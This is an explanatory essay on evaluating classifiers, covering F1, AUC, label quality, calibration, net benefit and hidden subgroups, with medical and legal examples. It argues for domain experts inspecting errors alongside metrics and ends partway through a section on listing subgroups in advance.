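# Domain experts as evaluators of classifiers: finding the errors that micro-F1 and ROC curves hide

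## How classifiers are scored and what counts as an error

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, for example X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or news stories into politics, sport and other topics. Its developers usually judge it on a test set, a collection of items that already have labels, and summarise its performance over the whole set with an aggregate metric, which is a single number or curve. Expert review is slower. A domain expert (a person trained in the subject matter, such as a radiologist or a lawyer) examines individual decisions to find which ones are wrong and what the errors have in common. The two methods can disagree, because a classifier with an excellent average may still fail on one recognisable kind of case. Understanding why requires knowing how the metrics work and also where the labels come from, which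 gets less attention.

### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers give each item a score, then compare the score with a threshold to choose a class. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) describe this general form in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*. Items that score above the threshold go into the positive class, usually the thing one is looking for, and all others go into the negative class. The threshold that a hospital or company uses in practice is the classifier's operating point.

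With two classes, every item in the test set falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which are labeled "fracture".

| | Label: fracture | Label: no fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: fracture | 30 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 40 |
| Classifier: no fracture | 20 false negatives (FN) | 940 true negatives (TN) | 960 |
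| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of labelled fractures that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 30/50 = 0.60. Specificity is the share of X-rays labelled "no fracture" that the classifier leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 940/950 = 0.99. Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that carry the fracture label: TP / (TP + FP) = 30/40 = 0.75. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match their labels, is 970/1,000 = 0.97, but a program that always answered "no fracture" would reach 0.95.

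Precision, unlike recall and specificity, depends on how common the positive class is. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with 99% recall and 99% specificity. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

F1 combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

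For the fractures, F1 is 60/90 = 0.67. The formula leaves out true negatives, which suits document search, where the many irrelevant documents correctly ignored should not inflate the score. A drawback is that F1, unlike precision or recall, is not the probability of anything.

### Micro-F1, macro-F1 and the ROC curve

A classifier with many classes has a separate precision, recall and F1 for each of them, which one gets by treating that class as positive and everything else as negative. Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all classes and applies the F1 formula once, to the totals. Macro-F1 computes F1 class by class and takes the plain average:

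macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + F1 of class 2 + … + F1 of class n) / n

The X-ray table can illustrate both macro-F1 and micro-F1 if "no fracture" counts as a class. Its F1 is 1,880/1,910 = 0.98, so macro-F1 is the average of 0.67 and 0.98, or 0.83. For micro-F1, the pooled counts are 970 true positives, 30 false positives and 30 false negatives, which gives 1,940/2,000 = 0.97, the same as the accuracy. The two scores always match when each item has exactly one label and gets exactly one prediction, because every wrong decision is then a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the class on the label, which makes the two error totals equal. Opitz (2024) proves this in general in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Micro-F1 gives every item the same weight, so a rare class has little effect on it, while macro-F1 gives the 50 fractures as much weight as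 the 950 other X-rays.

Opitz found that the name "macro-F1" is also used for a second metric, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two versions give nearly the same score on the invented counts (0.825 and 0.828), but they can differ by as much as 0.5.

F1 and accuracy describe a classifier at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, covers all of them. If one lowers the threshold, the classifier flags more X-rays, and so it catches more fractures and raises more false alarms. The curve plots the true positive rate (recall again) against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), for every possible threshold. The table is a single point on it, 0.60 up and 0.01 across. A lower threshold might catch 45 of the 50 fractures at the cost of 95 false alarms, which is the point 0.90 up and 0.10 across. AUC is the area under the curve. Random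 scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1, and the area has a neat interpretation:

AUC = probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative (ties count half)

AUC measures how well the scores rank the items and does not depend on a chosen threshold. Hand and colleagues caution that a ranking of classifiers by AUC may not hold at the threshold used in practice.

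### Where the labels come from

All of these formulas assume that the reference label is correct, meaning the answer against which evaluators score a prediction. But reference labels come from sources that differ a good deal in quality.

The simplest source of labels is one annotator. A 2025 survey of medical software for eye images, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, covered 167 datasets that developers and researchers had used to measure the software's accuracy. One grader had labelled 29 of them, two graders 43, and three or more graders 41. There was no information on the number of graders for the other 54. The graders typically worked from the same images as the software.

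With several annotators, a common rule is the majority vote, which is simple but discards the level of agreement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that two votes out of three mean something very different from three out of three, yet both yield the same label.

Adjudication, in which several experts settle a disputed label, takes more work. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a 2026 eye-screening study, three retina specialists labelled each photograph independently, then reviewed the disputed ones with their colleagues' answers in view, and a senior ophthalmologist decided any that were still disputed. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had radiologists discuss chest X-rays anonymously online in panels of three,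 and the panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. But a panel can agree on a wrong answer. Two panels discussed the same suspected pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and reached opposite conclusions. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat an adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have tipped the majority the other way.

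A label is better still when it comes from a source other than the input itself. The 2020 primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue samples, follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and clinical outcomes as such sources. These exist only for some patients, so a test set may use different sources for different patients. An example passage in the 2025 paper *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* uses the pathology report for patients who had surgery and the consensus of two radiologists for those who did not. Labels based on tissue can also be wrong. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, even microscopic examination of tissue reaches only moderate agreement in dermatology.

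The choice of label can change what a score means. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the label was a human reading of the same image that the software received. A high score then means that the software agrees with a reader, but the image may not show the disease. In a comparison with tissue from cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions. If a model merely reproduced such readings, with a reported recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, it would find 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%, of the real lesions. This is a hypothetical scenario, because a real model might find more or fewer of the lesions that readers miss than the calculation assumes. One family of commercial software reached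 92.3% recall against readers of the same X-rays and, in a separate study, 47.9% against CT scans that specialists had read blind. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

An "error" in an evaluation is therefore a mismatch with a label, which may be the classifier's fault, the annotator's, or nobody's. *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* (Gala, 2026) lists several overlaps between classes in the photograph collection ImageNet, including "sofa" and "studio couch". A classifier that picks the one that doesn't match the label is scored as wrong. Gala also cites a check of Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of skin photographs, in which a dermatologist examined 504 images and judged 3.4% to be wrongly labelled. Another 25.5% looked compatible with the label but didn't clearly establish it. The problem is more serious when the classifier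 and annotator make the same mistake, because the confusion matrix then counts it as a correct prediction.

### Three meanings of "hard case"

Talk of "hard cases" runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

A score near the threshold reflects the model, and the item itself may be easy to classify. For example, a model might give a score of 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.50, to a fracture any radiologist would spot, because the training data held few fractures of that bone. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) discusses intricate class boundaries and sparse training examples, two sources of difficulty that apply here. More data or a better model may correct the score.

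More training will not resolve disagreement caused by a vague class definition. While preparing their study, Duggan and colleagues found heavy disagreement over "mild" and "no" pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), so they counted only edema that was at least moderate.

The input may also lack the information needed to decide. Whether a tooth has a lesion at its root is well defined, but Alkhattab and Bokhary cite simulations in which lesions smaller than 3 mm and confined to the spongy bone around a molar were invisible on X-rays. Nobody can detect such a lesion from the X-ray, so a different measurement is needed, such as a CT scan. Ho calls both vague definitions and missing information "class ambiguity", because in both cases no classifier can distinguish the classes using the features it has.

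A borderline case is one near the edge between two classes, either by the model's score or by the class definition. An ambiguous case is one on which competent experts disagree although they have the same information. Scores near the threshold are a poor guide to which cases are ambiguous. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers, compared their uncertainty with the spread of human votes on the same pictures, and found rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. For 33.5% of the pictures in a set of faces, all eight models chose the same emotion while the human raters disagreed. The figure was 50.4% for small photographs of animals and vehicles, but about 51 people had labelled each of those, and one mistaken click was enough to count as disagreement.

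Results on text can be worse. In a content moderation test, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.04 between a model's confidence and disagreement among raters. The model was often most confident about the sarcastic and coded comments that divided raters. Breaking the question into small sub-questions and measuring the spread of the answers raised the correlation to 0.60, so there is a usable signal, but the plain confidence score doesn't capture it.

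### Agreement, and who counts as an expert

Two raters who flip coins will agree half the time. Kappa measures agreement with this sort of luck taken out:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. Both call the same 6 abnormal and the same 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so pₒ = 17/20 = 0.85. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so pₑ = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69, which means the two disagree about 31% as often as they would by chance. A kappa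 of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

This is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters; Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. The formula also works when a classifier replaces one of the raters. For the X-ray table, accuracy is 0.97 but kappa is only 0.65. Even a high kappa does not show that the raters are right, since two dentists may agree perfectly and both miss a lesion that the X-ray does not show.

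It also matters who the raters are, and researchers are often vague about this. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers found by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert", and 51 of them gave no explicit criterion for expertise. The rest mostly used education or certification, profession, or time on the job. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Here, a domain expert means someone trained in the subject of the material being classified, such as radiology for chest X-rays or law for contracts; skill in machine learning is not enough. Díaz and Smith also found that experts mostly supplied labels and facts, with only four instances of experts helping to decide what the system should predict.

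Researchers disagree about how far to trust a score and what to use alongside it. Some think the problem is badly chosen metrics and that better ones are enough. Others want domain experts to inspect the errors case by case, because experts can recognise what the wrong decisions have in common. A third group would instead use software to search the test set for groups of cases with high error. A fourth, which includes Elangovan and colleagues, doubts the labels themselves, arguing that borderline cases have no single correct label.

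## The view that better metrics are enough

All sides accept that a high score can hide a bad failure, because this follows from the metrics' formulas, but they disagree about the remedy. People who trust metrics think that an evaluator who misses such a failure has usually reported the wrong number, or too few numbers, and should report better ones.

### How micro-F1 loses a small class

With one label per item, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each wrong decision adds one false positive and one false negative to the pooled counts. If k of n items are right, the algebra is short:

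micro-F1 = 2k / (2k + (n − k) + (n − k)) = 2k / 2n = k / n

One can also write the score as a sum over classes, because the number of right answers in a class is the size of the class times its recall:

micro-F1 = (share of class 1 × recall of class 1) + (share of class 2 × recall of class 2) + …

So a class that holds 2% of the items can never move the score by more than 0.02, whatever happens inside it.

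Take a hypothetical classifier that sorts 1,000 documents into three classes.

| Label | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 882 | 15 | 3 | 900 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 10 | 68 | 2 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| C | 13 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Micro-F1 is (882 + 68 + 5) / 1,000 = 0.955, although the classifier gets 15 of the 20 class C documents wrong. If it got all 20 wrong, the score would be 0.950, and if it got all 20 right, 0.970. Optimizing for micro-F1 could even make class C worse, since a new version that got six more class A documents right but all 20 class C documents wrong would score 0.956.

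When an item can carry several labels at once, micro-F1 no longer equals accuracy, but common labels still dominate it. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) gives an example from a collection of Reuters news stories. One version of the classifier always filled its first slot with "earn", a very common label in that collection, and scored 41.6 out of 100 on micro-F1 and 10.9 on macro-F1. Asking the model about each label separately raised macro-F1 to 38.2 but barely changed micro-F1, so micro-F1 alone would have made the two versions look equally good.

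A legal example shows the same problem. UK courts do not tag their judgments by topic, so Sargeant, Izzidien and Steffek (2025), in *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model*, used the language model Claude 3 Opus to assign one of 108 areas of law to each of 3,078 summary judgment cases, which concern a procedure for deciding a claim without a full trial. One author, a qualified solicitor, then checked a random sample of 342 cases and corrected the wrong labels. The model had labelled 298 correctly, so accuracy and micro-F1 were both 0.87. But it got none of the six planning cases right and only one of the three fraud cases, and only 3 of the about 19 cases it filed under civil mediation belonged there.

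Macro-F1 is supposed to expose a failing class, but here it was also 0.87. This is because at least fourteen areas of law had only one case each in the sample, and the model classified all of those cases correctly, giving each area an F1 of 1.00. Each of those cases counted as much as all six planning cases, or all 65 contract cases. Weighting classes equally stops large classes from hiding errors in a small one, but many tiny, easy classes can still hide a failing one. Sargeant and colleagues at first took the matching scores as a sign that the classifier "manages both large and small classes reasonably well", but then found exceptions in their class-by-class table.

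Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the solicitor checked the model's answers instead of labelling the cases blind, which may have biased the labels in the model's favour. Neither limitation is a reason to trust the average. The table also shows that in 26 of the cases the model got wrong, its second choice of topic was correct, and in 25 of those its first choice was one of the dispute resolution categories. Every court case is a dispute, so the model could easily choose a category with that name by mistake.

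### How AUC loses a group, and the threshold

To see why the area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, set the threshold above every score and lower it past one item at a time. When the threshold passes a positive, the curve goes up a step. When it passes a negative, the curve moves right by one step, whose width is 1 divided by the number of negatives. Each step to the right adds a thin column of area. The height of the column is the share of positives already above the threshold, which is the share of positives that outscore this particular negative. Adding up the columns gives the average of that share over all the negatives, or in other words the proportion of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. (If a positive and a negative tie, the curve moves diagonally and the pair counts half.)

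Since AUC is an average over pairs, it splits into groups just as micro-F1 splits into classes. Suppose 90% of the fractures in a test set are obvious and 10% are hairline fractures, and the classifier has to tell both from the same healthy X-rays. If a random obvious fracture outscores a random healthy X-ray 98% of the time and a random hairline fracture does so 60% of the time, then

AUC = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.942

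The classifier is not much better than chance on hairline fractures, yet most readers would call its overall score of 0.942 excellent. If it were exactly at chance on those fractures, the overall score would still be 0.932.

The negatives can belong to groups too. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove that AUC is then a weighted mean over every pairing of a group of positives with a group of negatives:

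AUC = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (share of positives in group i) × (share of negatives in group j) × AUCᵢⱼ

Here AUCᵢⱼ is the chance that a random positive from group i outscores a random negative from group j. This decomposition is presented as the first formal one of its kind, though *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) had already given a version for two groups. The toy example has six items in two groups. Eight of the nine positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.889. The wrongly ordered pair is one of only two within the second group, so the AUC within that group is 0.5.

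AUC gives little weight to how well a model ranks cases within a small group. If a group holds 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, comparisons within the group make up 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the total. A bank that wants to know which applicants with a short credit history will default needs the model to rank those applicants against one another. If they are a group of this size, 99% of the AUC comes from other comparisons.

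AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also doesn't show how a classifier performs at a particular threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. A common rule is to choose the more extensive surgery when the probability reaches 10%. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours. Dividing every probability by 100 would preserve their order, so the AUC would still be 0.91. But no probability could then exceed 1%, so under the same rule all 434 women with cancer would be sent for the less extensive surgery.

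Nobody would release a model whose probabilities were a hundred times too small, but a smaller error of the same kind is easy to miss. When ADNEX was tested, for example, the women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

### The case for metrics

One argument for metrics is that an expert's error count is hard to interpret without knowing how the expert found the errors. Suppose a lawyer reads some of a document classifier's output and reports ten terrible mistakes. We can't judge the classifier from that count without knowing whether the lawyer read fifty documents or five thousand, and whether they were a fair sample or the ones that looked suspicious. If a second lawyer finds only four mistakes in a rival classifier's output, the rival may be better, or the second lawyer may have rushed.

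Readers can answer questions of this kind from the score of 0.955. If the 1,000 documents are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.97, whereas a handful of striking errors comes with no margin of error. Anyone can run a rival classifier on the same documents and compare the scores. Statisticians also know how to handle many of the harder cases. For example, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) studies how to put reliable intervals around recall, micro-F1, macro-F1 and other metrics when the data come in clusters, such as several scans of one patient.

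A representative sample is a demanding requirement, and regulators treat it as one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA asks manufacturers to start by making sure their validation data represent the device's intended patients.

The defenders' other main argument is that the failures above come from choosing metrics badly. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) argue this most directly in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They were responding to *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2023), which blamed the metric for a range of bad practice in predicting outcomes such as reoffending and school dropout. Baker and colleagues accept that most of this bad practice exists, but they blame reliance on any single metric rather than AUC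 itself. AUC does not show whether a model works well for one group and badly for another, but neither does accuracy, F1 or any other common metric that lacks a penalty for gaps between groups. Accuracy also ignores calibration, as AUC does.

They also have a point about the critics' evidence. *The Misuse of AUC* faulted a report on school dropout for judging its models by AUC alone. The report was a guide for practitioners, and its authors considered nine metrics when they wrote up the same models for a technical audience.

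There is plenty of evidence that people choose metrics badly. Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of classifier studies in which about 97% of the reported results were plain error rates. They also ran four classifiers on two datasets, ranked them by ten metrics, and found that the ranking could change radically with the metric. Opitz read the overview papers of 42 recent classification contests in language processing. Only 10.9% of the papers gave a sensible argument for their metric, and 73.8% gave none or used a phrase like "as is standard". If people pick metrics this way, it is too early to conclude that metrics cannot evaluate classifiers adequately.

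Newer guidance makes the same argument. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, expect metrics to give conflicting results whenever classes differ in size or errors differ in how much harm they do, since each metric penalises errors differently. They want evaluators to decide what matters in the application before choosing a metric. ISO/IEC also published a technical specification, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), and marked it for revision in October 2025.

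Most of these authors hold a weaker view than "better metrics are enough", and none argues against reading individual errors. The strong view is still worth testing, because a company that reports a full set of good metrics may well believe that it has finished evaluating its classifier.

### The repairs

The easiest fix is to report recall and F1 for every class. In the document example, this takes three lines and reveals the problem with class C. The macro-F1 of 0.71 also indicates a problem, but doesn't show which class has it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different example, in which micro-F1 is 80.0%, macro-F1 is 75.7% and one class has a recall of 50%.

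Opitz gives another reason to prefer the full list. In a 2017 contest to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral, the organisers ranked systems by macro recall, the plain average of recall over the classes. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-place system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The winner's average was about one point higher, but someone who didn't know which kind of tweet would be most common might reasonably prefer the fifth-place system.

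Recall by class is also useful when the mix of classes changes. Suppose another office receives documents that are 50% class A, 30% B and 20% C. The classifier's expected accuracy there is 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.795. The office can calculate this without labeling any new documents. The calculation assumes that class A documents in the new office resemble those in the old one.

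For rare positives, many authors recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The fraud detector whose alarms were 91% false looks nearly perfect on the ROC curve, with a true positive rate of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.01. Liu and colleagues explain that the ROC curve divides false alarms by the huge number of legitimate transactions, so the rate stays low even when there are many false alarms. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on reporting the performance of diagnostic AI, also finds precision-recall curves more informative for rare conditions.

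Van Calster and colleagues flatly reject the claim that AUC is misleading when positives are rare. In their view, it measures how well the scores separate the two classes, and people blame it for not measuring something else. They object that the area under the precision-recall curve changes with how common the disease is, has no simple interpretation and leaves out the true negatives, who in medicine are healthy people spared a treatment. They dislike F1 even more, the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that failed both of their tests. One test is whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and the other is whether the measure either captures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

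Knowing the operating point settles much of this disagreement. A hospital or a bank uses one threshold, or a few, and can report precision, recall and the raw counts at each. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking neighbouring thresholds, because data drift, and using a partial AUC, which covers only the relevant part of the curve. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC too. They see no principled way to decide where the relevant part begins, because the minimum acceptable recall depends on how common the disease is and on the specificity.

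The next repair is to say what errors cost. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use the standard formula from decision analysis:

expected cost = (share of positives × share of positives missed × cost of a miss) + (share of negatives × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm)

For the 1,000 X-rays, the first threshold gives 20 missed fractures and 10 false alarms, and the lower one gives 5 and 95. If both errors cost the same, the first threshold has the lower total cost, 30 units against 100. If a missed fracture costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, a ratio Provost and Fawcett use in one of their scenarios, the totals are 510 and 220, and the lower threshold is better. The lower threshold adds 85 false alarms and avoids 15 missed fractures, so the totals are equal at a cost ratio of 85 to 15, or about 5.7, a number that neither F1 nor AUC contains.

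Medical statisticians often build the costs into a measure called net benefit. A doctor who operates whenever the probability of cancer reaches 10% is accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each unnecessary operation should count for a ninth as much. In general, for a threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

For ADNEX at 10% this is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.443. The figure is meaningful only in comparison with the simplest policy, giving all 894 women the more extensive operation, which scores 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9) = 0.428. The model's advantage of 0.014 is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women with no additional cancers missed. That is a useful gain, but a reader who knew only the AUC of 0.91 might have expected a larger one.

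The remaining way to improve the metrics is to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%, about 20% turn out positive. Accuracy and F1 don't measure this, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, also warns. They can even get worse when calibration improves. This happened at the 10% threshold when Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX so that its probabilities fitted the new patients better. The adjusted model caught more of the cancers but raised more false alarms. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, although the 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad.

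*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) recommends evaluating a medical model with AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the scores for patients with and without the disease.

On the view that better metrics are enough, experts say what matters before the test and are not needed to judge the results. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds, from 5% to 40%, that no formula could have supplied.

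A bank that suspects short credit histories are a problem can compute every metric separately for those applicants. The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft refers to AUC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and studies that break results down by subgroup. Practice is less consistent. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a trade report on a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, notes that many fairness metrics lack a clear definition or clinical validation, and that combinations of characteristics get less attention than single ones.

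Together, the repairs deal with class C, the threshold and unequal costs. They also deal with the hairline fractures, but only if somebody has recorded which fractures are hairline.

### A group without a label

The view fails on that last condition. The classifier got 18 of the 900 documents in class A wrong. Suppose 30 of the 900 are scans of handwritten letters, and the test data do not record which ones. The 18 errors might be scattered through the class, or 15 of them might be handwritten letters.

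| | Errors scattered | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 30 handwritten letters | 1 | 15 |
| Errors among the other 870 documents | 17 | 3 |
| Recall on handwritten letters | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Recall on class A | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

In the right-hand column, the classifier gets half of the handwritten letters wrong, but the bottom three rows do not change. Micro-F1, macro-F1 and the recall of each class all come from the same nine counts in the confusion matrix, and moving an error from one class A document to another leaves those counts unchanged. Cost weights do not help, since they multiply the same counts. Class A also appears to be the best classified of the three classes, so an evaluator would look there last.

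Metrics based on the scores are a little more sensitive. If the classifier is very confident about its mistakes on the handwritten letters, a measure such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) will get worse. But the Brier score is also an average, as Sudjianto and Liu show, and these 30 letters contribute in proportion to their 3% share of the test set. Someone who saw a slightly worse total could not tell from it that handwriting was the cause. Perfect calibration for every combination of characteristics would rule the problem out, but Van Calster and colleagues consider that unachievable in practice.

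A larger test set does not help either. With 100,000 documents, the confidence interval around 0.955 would shrink to about a tenth of its width, but the handwritten letters would still be in class A without a label. A known margin of error is a strength of metrics, but it applies only to the quantity one has chosen to measure.

The concentration of errors in handwritten letters matters because the mix of documents changes. If a third of the class A documents at another office are handwritten, recall on the class drops from 0.98 to about 0.83, and the calculation that applied the first office's recall to the second gives the wrong answer. The people who write by hand may also share another trait, such as age, and they would bear nearly all of the errors in the class. A defender might reply that 15 errors in 1,000 documents is a small matter, and that losing 15 handwritten letters is no worse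 than losing 15 assorted documents. That would be right if the mix never changed and every error did equal harm.

The better reply is that someone could label the handwritten letters and compute their recall. This would expose the failure, and a clerk could do the labelling in an afternoon, but only after someone has thought of handwriting. The list of characteristics one might think of has no natural end. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as handwritten or typed, already give 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of documents in the test set. Reviewers of hip-fracture and chest X-ray classifiers have found failures in groups that the test data did not label, so the difficulty also arises outside this invented example.

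Some recent work tries to avoid specifying groups in advance by using the metric to find them. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) estimates how well a model ranks people in the neighbourhood of each individual. The paper applies this method to a model of cardiovascular risk, with data from a US national health survey, and uses the estimates to divide the test set into a half where the model ranked people better and a half where it ranked them worse. The ordinary AUC was 0.88 in the first half and 0.78 in the second. The split does not identify a type of patient, so someone still has to work out what the people in the second half have in common.

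## The view that domain experts should inspect the errors

Advocates of expert review want a specialist to read a classifier's wrong decisions one at a time and find out what they have in common. The Australian radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, writing with computer scientists and other doctors, makes the fullest case for this approach.

### Rare cases, coarse labels and strange mistakes

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out that the classes in a medical test set are usually coarser than the distinctions doctors work with. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and near its edge, and these look different on a scan. If nobody has labelled them separately, each is a hidden subgroup, a recognisable set of cases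 with no label of its own. The researchers call this problem "hidden stratification".

The handwritten letters pose the same problem, but in medicine serious diseases also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so mistakes may do the most harm in the small group that barely affects the average. The paper calls this pattern a rough truism and offers no data for it, but the argument holds even if it is true only some of the time. Specialists also spend much of their training on rare and dangerous variants, so a model that matches them on average may do worse than they do on those cases.

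Models also make mistakes that no specialist would. A standard example is a model that calls any dog-like animal a wolf if there is snow in the picture. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) contrast such mistakes with those of people who read medical images. Some 60–70% of human errors are failures of perception, which occur because the finding is subtle, the reader doesn't search the whole image, or the reader stops after finding one abnormality. Fatigue doesn't affect how software searches an image, but the software may learn to recognise skin cancer by the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. A person and a program with the same error rate can therefore harm different patients, and a hospital's safeguards against human mistakes may not catch the program's.

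Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should look for the worst mistake a system could make as well as measure its best performance. They also count a correct answer as an error if the model reached it for a bad reason, because the same reasoning is likely to fail later. A correct cancer diagnosis that depends on an ink mark is a true positive in the confusion matrix, so no metric computed from the matrix can reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues use the term "failure mode" for a pattern of errors that recurs under particular conditions.

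These researchers still report AUC and don't argue for dropping metrics, nor do they think expert review is the best possible test. In the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) accepts that a randomised trial is better because it measures what happens to patients. But trials are slow and expensive, and regulators let many products onto the market without one. The thesis describes exhaustive labelling, subset testing and audits as time-consuming but the only reliable methods then available, though advocates of automated search would now dispute this.

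### Listing subgroups in advance or finding them in the errors

An expert can look for hidden subgroups before or after seeing the classifier's output.

An expert first completes the schema, which is the set of labels in use, by writing a fuller list of subclasses, and someone labels the test set accordingly. Ordinary metrics then work for each subclass. The training data, which may be a hundred times larger, does not need to be relabeled.

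Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, used this method on a model that detects hip fractures. A radiologist listed where and how the bone can break, including four grades of displacement: subtle (little or no step in the bone's outer surface), mild (pieces shifted by up to the thickness of the bone's hard outer layer), moderate (up to half the width of the bone) and severe (more than half). A radiologist knows which differences change how a fracture looks and how doctors treat it, whereas a programmer without that knowledge could have divided the same X-rays by brightness or file size.

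Because the list is written before the results are known, experts can agree on it without knowing which choices would make the model look better. A professional body could publish a standard list. But schema completion misses any subgroup that nobody thought to list, and lists go out of date as new treatments leave new devices visible on scans.

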